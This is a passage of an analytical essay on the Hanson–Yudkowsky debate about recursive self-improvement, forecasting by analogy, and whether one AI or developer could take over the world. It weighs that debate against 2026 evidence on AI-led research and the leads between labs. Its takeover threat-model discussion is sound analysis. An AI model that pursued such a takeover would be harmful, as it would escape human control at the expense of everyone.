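Hanson had more confidence in the recent evidence. Humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by roughly similar factors, but Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require a much bigger jump for humans than for farming or industry. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the figure for humans rests on Hanson's doubtful comparison of brain sizes with population.

Hanson's argument about causes is better. Writing can't have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. The first farms are also thousands of years older than writing. Hanson thought people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. As for industry, scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that the Industrial Revolution needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense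 economy could support.

Hanson agreed that, all else being equal, changes to the meta level probably matter more than other innovations. But if that connection was as loose as history suggested, full AGI might be less dramatic than Yudkowsky expected. An AI could have complete power to change its own design and still lack "anything like the wisdom" to do so usefully.

### Yudkowsky's answers, and whether Hanson read him fairly

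In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky said that Hanson was overinterpreting him a bit, and that he hadn't thought of farming when he considered major innovations. He now suggested that farming had mattered indirectly, because it fed a hundred times as many people, though badly, and its surpluses eventually supported governments, specialists and cities, where people invented writing.

Hanson replied by asking why anyone should expect a future change to the meta level to cause a speedup if past speedups had no connection with such changes.

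Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 21 November, in two posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate. In "Observing Optimization" he wrote that it hadn't occurred to him to derive such predictions, because growth is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy. It may replace the old kind, and if rabbits are limited, the land will then support fewer wolves even though the design has improved. To see whether sex sped up evolution, Yudkowsky would look at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones when conditions change, which is hard to tell from fossils.

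In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky divided the speed of optimization into three parts: how many good improvements are within easy reach, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the process uses them. An innovation can have a huge effect through any of these. For example, the first many-celled animals opened up an enormous range of new designs without changing how selection worked. Changes to the meta level, the optimization process itself, had been rare, so most of history consisted of other kinds of change. He rejected the label "meta-level determinism" and restated his thesis: if history looked like this without recursion, "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion."

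Even Yudkowsky found his new scheme hard to apply. He called it a matter of taste whether cells had changed the meta level, and when he got to DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

Yudkowsky had written in the June essay that when a change like sex or science reaches the meta level, history enters a new epoch and "everything proceeds faster from there". That reads as a claim about when things sped up, so Hanson was right to check it. But Hanson read the essay too strictly by adding the ranking by size. Yudkowsky had already said there that ordinary inventions could accelerate progress by opening the way to others, so a large jump from farming doesn't refute the essay.

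Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used "meta" differently. Hanson defined meta-innovations as the ones that raised the growth rate, so they always coincide with jumps in growth. Yudkowsky meant changes to the process that produces designs, and whether those coincide with jumps is a question for historians and biologists.

Yudkowsky's defence also meant that history could not count for much for or against his theory, because he allowed that any innovation might have a large or small effect. Hanson commented that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there were some other data. Yudkowsky replied that he needed much less precision than Hanson did, because he wasn't trying to predict a doubling time. He only doubted that the curves would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth transition. The distinction is reasonable, but to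 call the range narrow he still needed evidence about the curves, and he had offered little beyond the evolution of human brains.

### AI research by AI in 2025 and 2026

Such evidence has begun to appear, because AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Claude did none of the measured kinds of work entirely on its own. Anthropic used Claude models to rate about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, so the estimate depends partly on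 Claude's judgement of its own role.

The evaluation group METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

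*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability report of 20 November, covers public models, which do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to test takes the sort of judgement an AI would need to direct its own improvement, and Hanson had doubted that an AI would gain that judgement from being able to modify itself.

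None of this is the closed loop Yudkowsky described, because Claude helps people build its successor and people still supervise the work. He had also imagined an AI that fully understood its own design, whereas current models consist largely of learned numbers that nobody understands in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats full recursive self-improvement as still to come, possibly within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer it to all its human researchers.

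Still, the meta level is less protected than it was in 2008. Models now do some of the work that determines how good the next models will be, and if METR is right, this has already sped up progress. A doubled pace could keep accelerating or level off, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

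## Whether the past can predict AI, and whether one AI could take over

Much of Hanson and Yudkowsky's June exchange was about whether anything in the past resembles advanced AI closely enough to help forecast it. The answer mattered a great deal to whether the first group to build such an AI could take over the world, a question they had barely begun to discuss.

### Hanson's warning about excuses

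In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a future singularity took the inside view, imagining in detail how it might happen, and forgot how quickly errors build up. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story is only 35% likely. Hanson preferred to look at the earlier jumps in growth, which gave him his doubling time of a week to a month.

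He also anticipated the objection that AI is a special case. People keep taking the inside view even after hearing that the outside view works better, he wrote, because it lets them show off what they know. They usually say their own case is exceptional, as people had said of the dotcom economy. He promised to listen to such arguments about AI with "a wary open mind".

This meant that any difference critics pointed out between AI and farming would sound like one of the excuses Hanson had predicted. Yudkowsky later said this passage had annoyed him enough to write a parable.

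Hanson did have good evidence that people plan badly, some of which Yudkowsky described in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In one experiment, people who wrote down where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days before the deadline but handed them in one day before, just as they had with earlier essays. But Hanson had only four singularities to go on, far fewer cases than the many essays those students had written.

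### Plato and the candle

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato argues that since waking and sleep follow each other in a cycle, the dead must return to life, so their souls must exist in Hades. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that life and death are not much like waking and sleep. Plato replies that software managers always say their project is different too, and then finish late.

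Phaecrinon asks why dying should be like falling asleep and not like a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. Plato thinks it self-evident that life is a cycle, because people grow strong and then weak, like the sun over a day. He also refuses to argue about reference classes, because a software manager could then choose the class of projects that finished on time. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to Plato's own choice of reference class too.

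Phaecrinon also points out that engineers sometimes succeed at things nobody has done before. They had no statistics on Moon landings before the first one, and very few arrangements of metal and fuel would have reached the Moon, so they had to calculate. Plato says that people trust such calculations only because engineers have a good record. Hanson later argued similarly in *Are Meta Views Outside Views?* that anyone who rejects an outside view because of a rule about when inside views work is relying on an outside view of forecasting methods. Someone could accept this argument and still think four loosely similar events are too few to forecast from.

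Yudkowsky thought there may be no good way to forecast a process that people don't understand and that nothing closely resembles. He still preferred the inside view, which means imagining how the process works, because two people who do that can at least argue about the same mechanism. If one person compares death to sleep and the other compares it to a candle, they have no way to settle the disagreement. But his dialogue ends with Plato's unanswered objection that two people taking the inside view might only agree on something foolish, and that either of the clashing comparisons might still predict better than the best inside view.

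### What makes two things comparable

Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best one. He said that inside and outside views usually have "roughly comparable value", which is much milder than his earlier warning about excuses.

His better argument was that uncertainty hurts both methods. The outside view requires choosing which cases to include, which features to compare and what kind of pattern to fit. The inside view requires picking a few factors to model and guessing how likely each possible value is. The less people know, the more room they have to disagree about these choices.

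In the comments, Yudkowsky ranked three kinds of forecast:

| Kind of forecast | Where it works | How reliable he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Precise inside view | Exact laws apply, as in aerospace engineering | Very strong, but takes a lot of effort |
| Outside view | There are many similar cases, as with Christmas shopping | Strong and easy |
| Imprecise inside view | The process is new, and people know only a little about its causes | Weak and easy to get wrong |

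He admitted that he understood AI far less well than aerospace engineers understand their field, so his own forecasts were of the weakest kind. But he also thought nobody could get a reliable outside view of something so new.

Hanson saw no sharp point at which comparisons become useless. He wrote that two things are worth comparing if both are examples of some useful abstraction. For example, a farm and a chip factory have little in common physically, but an economist can compare their returns on investment. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's inexperience with social science led him to underrate such abstractions.

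Yudkowsky then listed four features of advanced AI. He thought any one of them would be enough to stop people from predicting its doubling time by analogy with the human economy:

- It could rewrite every part of itself, including whatever does the rewriting.
- It could think at the speed of transistors.
- It could use molecular manufacturing, which means building things with control over individual molecules.
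- One mind could build another and choose its motives.

Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that people have always improved their ways of improving things and have slowly gained finer control over manufacturing, so these changes are part of the old system. Another reader had pointed out that people already improve themselves recursively, since overcoming one bias makes it easier to notice the next, and that nothing extraordinary had come of it. Someone else answered that reading a blog is rather different from rewriting one's own source code, and Yudkowsky agreed that the ability to rewrite everything was what mattered.

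The four features are not equally convincing. Hanson's brain emulations would also run on transistors, and he expected them to fit the historical pattern, so Yudkowsky needed a further argument about how much speed raises growth. Hanson had also argued that better manufacturing would affect only a small part of the economy. Self-rewriting is more convincing, because nobody has ever been able to redesign workers' brains. The ability to choose another mind's motives probably matters more for power than for growth, since an AI that can build loyal assistants needs to bargain less with others.

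On 22 June, Yudkowsky followed with his essay on surface analogies and deep causes. He wrote that a computer chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would do it, not because it resembles an abacus. He accused some AI researchers of expecting a neural network to think merely because it had many connected parts, like a brain. He thought people were most likely to go wrong with such comparisons when they had a motive for preferring one.

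Neural networks turned out to be an unfortunate example, because the most capable AI systems now use them. Yudkowsky had said that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the design would produce intelligence, but engineers did, largely by experiment. He was still right that a resemblance to the brain proves nothing by itself. But his forecast came from reasoning about causes in his own field, so its failure supports Hanson's distrust of inside views.

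On 23 June, in *Optimization and the Singularity*, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson made the same forecast whatever the next big invention was. If it was a series of drugs that each added 5 IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. For a self-improving AI, he expected a doubling time far shorter than the month Hanson forecast. Hanson replied in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that he did not expect all innovations to have the same effect, but did not know which would come next. This is a fair defence, but it makes the forecast less useful. Suppose drugs would bring a doubling time of seven years and AI a doubling time of one day. Someone who thought these equally likely and averaged them on a logarithmic scale would forecast about seven weeks, which would be badly wrong in either case.

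### Later rounds

Both men refined their positions in November. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that whether a comparison is "surface" depends on what changes in the meantime. He was happy to extend the steady improvement of computer chips from 2008 to 2015, but not past the point where minds a million times faster than human engineers design the chips. Past that point, he predicted only that progress would speed up, not by how much. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before, which is much more doubt than his June post suggests. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he argued that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. A hammer's colour does not affect how hard it hits, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to hang it on a wall.

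In 2010 Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson put it with farming and industry, and Yudkowsky could have put it with the origin of life. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had belonged in their class. Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to, but maintained that he had in the June 2008 post. By then Hanson also described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and the real disagreement was over which abstractions to trust.

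### Whether early adopters gain less each time

Hanson's argument against a takeover began on 19 June with *History of Transition Inequality*, where he compared four transitions.

| Transition | What the first group gained, according to Hanson |
|---|---|
| Many-celled life | A probably tiny lineage came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth |
| Humans | At most a few thousand people at some point gave rise to everyone alive now, and later waves out of Africa almost completely replaced earlier ones |
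| Farming | Invading farmers made up about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
| Industry | Western Europeans increased their share of the world's descendants by less than 2.5 times |

The figure for industry is a rough upper limit. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people in 2008 descended from them. Those numbers would allow a gain of about 2.8 times, but the difference from that figure hardly matters. On 20 June he concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in somebody's basement taking over the world.

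However, counting descendants is a poor way to measure the danger. Hanson admitted that Western Europe had gained more in wealth, and one of his readers objected that power is what matters. European states came to rule much of the world without their people's descendants becoming a majority of its population.

The table also mixes two kinds of contest. Many-celled life and, in a sense, humans were new kinds of organism, whereas early farmers and factory owners belonged to the same species as their neighbours, who could copy them. Farming and industry are the better guides to a contest between AI developers, but the arrival of humans, one of the most unequal transitions, may be closer to a contest between AI and humanity.

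### Hanson's three reasons

One of Hanson's three reasons for the pattern was that the economy came to double in fewer generations. At 25 years a generation, doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunters, 36 among farmers and less than one under industry. If a first mover's lead lasts a fixed fraction of the doubling time, the first mover now has fewer generations to displace everyone else.

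Software could reverse this trend. If an AI can copy itself in an hour, about 730 generations fit into a doubling time of one month. Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to generation times. But each copy needs a computer, so a shortage of chips would probably limit the leader long before the copying time did.

His second reason was that people had become better at sharing information. If groups can learn from each other, those without a new idea can adopt it and survive; otherwise it spreads only when the people who have it replace those who don't. A reader made the good objection that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, whereas the owners of an AI can keep its code on their own server. But keeping the code secret does not hide what the AI can do. Competitors can train a model on a stronger one's answers (distillation), and researchers take ideas with them when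 they change jobs.

Hanson's third reason was that groups find it harder to displace each other when they depend on each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe, because the whole region industrialized together. An AI company likewise needs chips, electricity and customers. This restraint would weaken if AI could do all the work of the company's suppliers, and it might disappear if the company's machines could also build and run factories. Speed matters too, because suppliers and governments can withhold cooperation only if they notice in time.

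Yudkowsky did not discuss any of these reasons in June. Hanson remarked on 23 June that Yudkowsky "has as yet said nothing" about what his theory implied for inequality. This was almost true, as Yudkowsky had only said in one clause that a self-improving AI need not cooperate with large societies of equals that had different goals, and had called this a separate topic. Yudkowsky posted *The Weak Inside View* in November. Hanson wrote the same day that he saw less than a 1% chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

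### How far ahead the leaders are in 2026

In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested that an outside view was a poor guide to how powerful AI could become but a good guide to how far a small team would get, which was not very far. He was right about small teams, as nobody built advanced AI in a basement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

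The leading companies are also close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with Google close behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. By 26 November OpenAI had also reached 174, according to Parekh, apparently on the same index. Companies also lead in different subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was best at mathematics but behind an Anthropic model at software engineering.

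Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how fast abilities spread beyond these companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap is larger in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Even so, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

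Governments and companies may be able to slow this spread. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Computing power is already very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues estimated that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022, and China about 10%.

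So far this looks more like Hanson's picture than a lone AI pulling away. But a three-month lead matters far more when growth is fast. If output doubles every 15 years, a 93-day lead puts the leader about 1% ahead. If the leader's resources double every month while rivals stand still, the same lead makes it eight times as large, and if they double every week, about 10,000 times. Hanson himself predicted those last two doubling times, so his conclusion depends on rivals catching up faster as growth speeds up. They might, since they would have AI to help them too.

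Raschka's figures are too scattered to show whether this is happening. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175, while Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. The figures also come from a period when people still direct AI research, so they can't be used to test what Yudkowsky expected from an AI that improves itself without help.

A better test will come if one developer automates its research almost completely. If several others do the same within months, and the gaps between them shrink as progress speeds up, Hanson will have been right about inequality. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if the first developer's lead kept growing even though its rivals had similar chips and knew roughly what it had done, and especially if that developer stopped needing outside suppliers. Public scores might not show such a lead in time because, as Raschka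 notes, companies may reach a given level well before they release a model.
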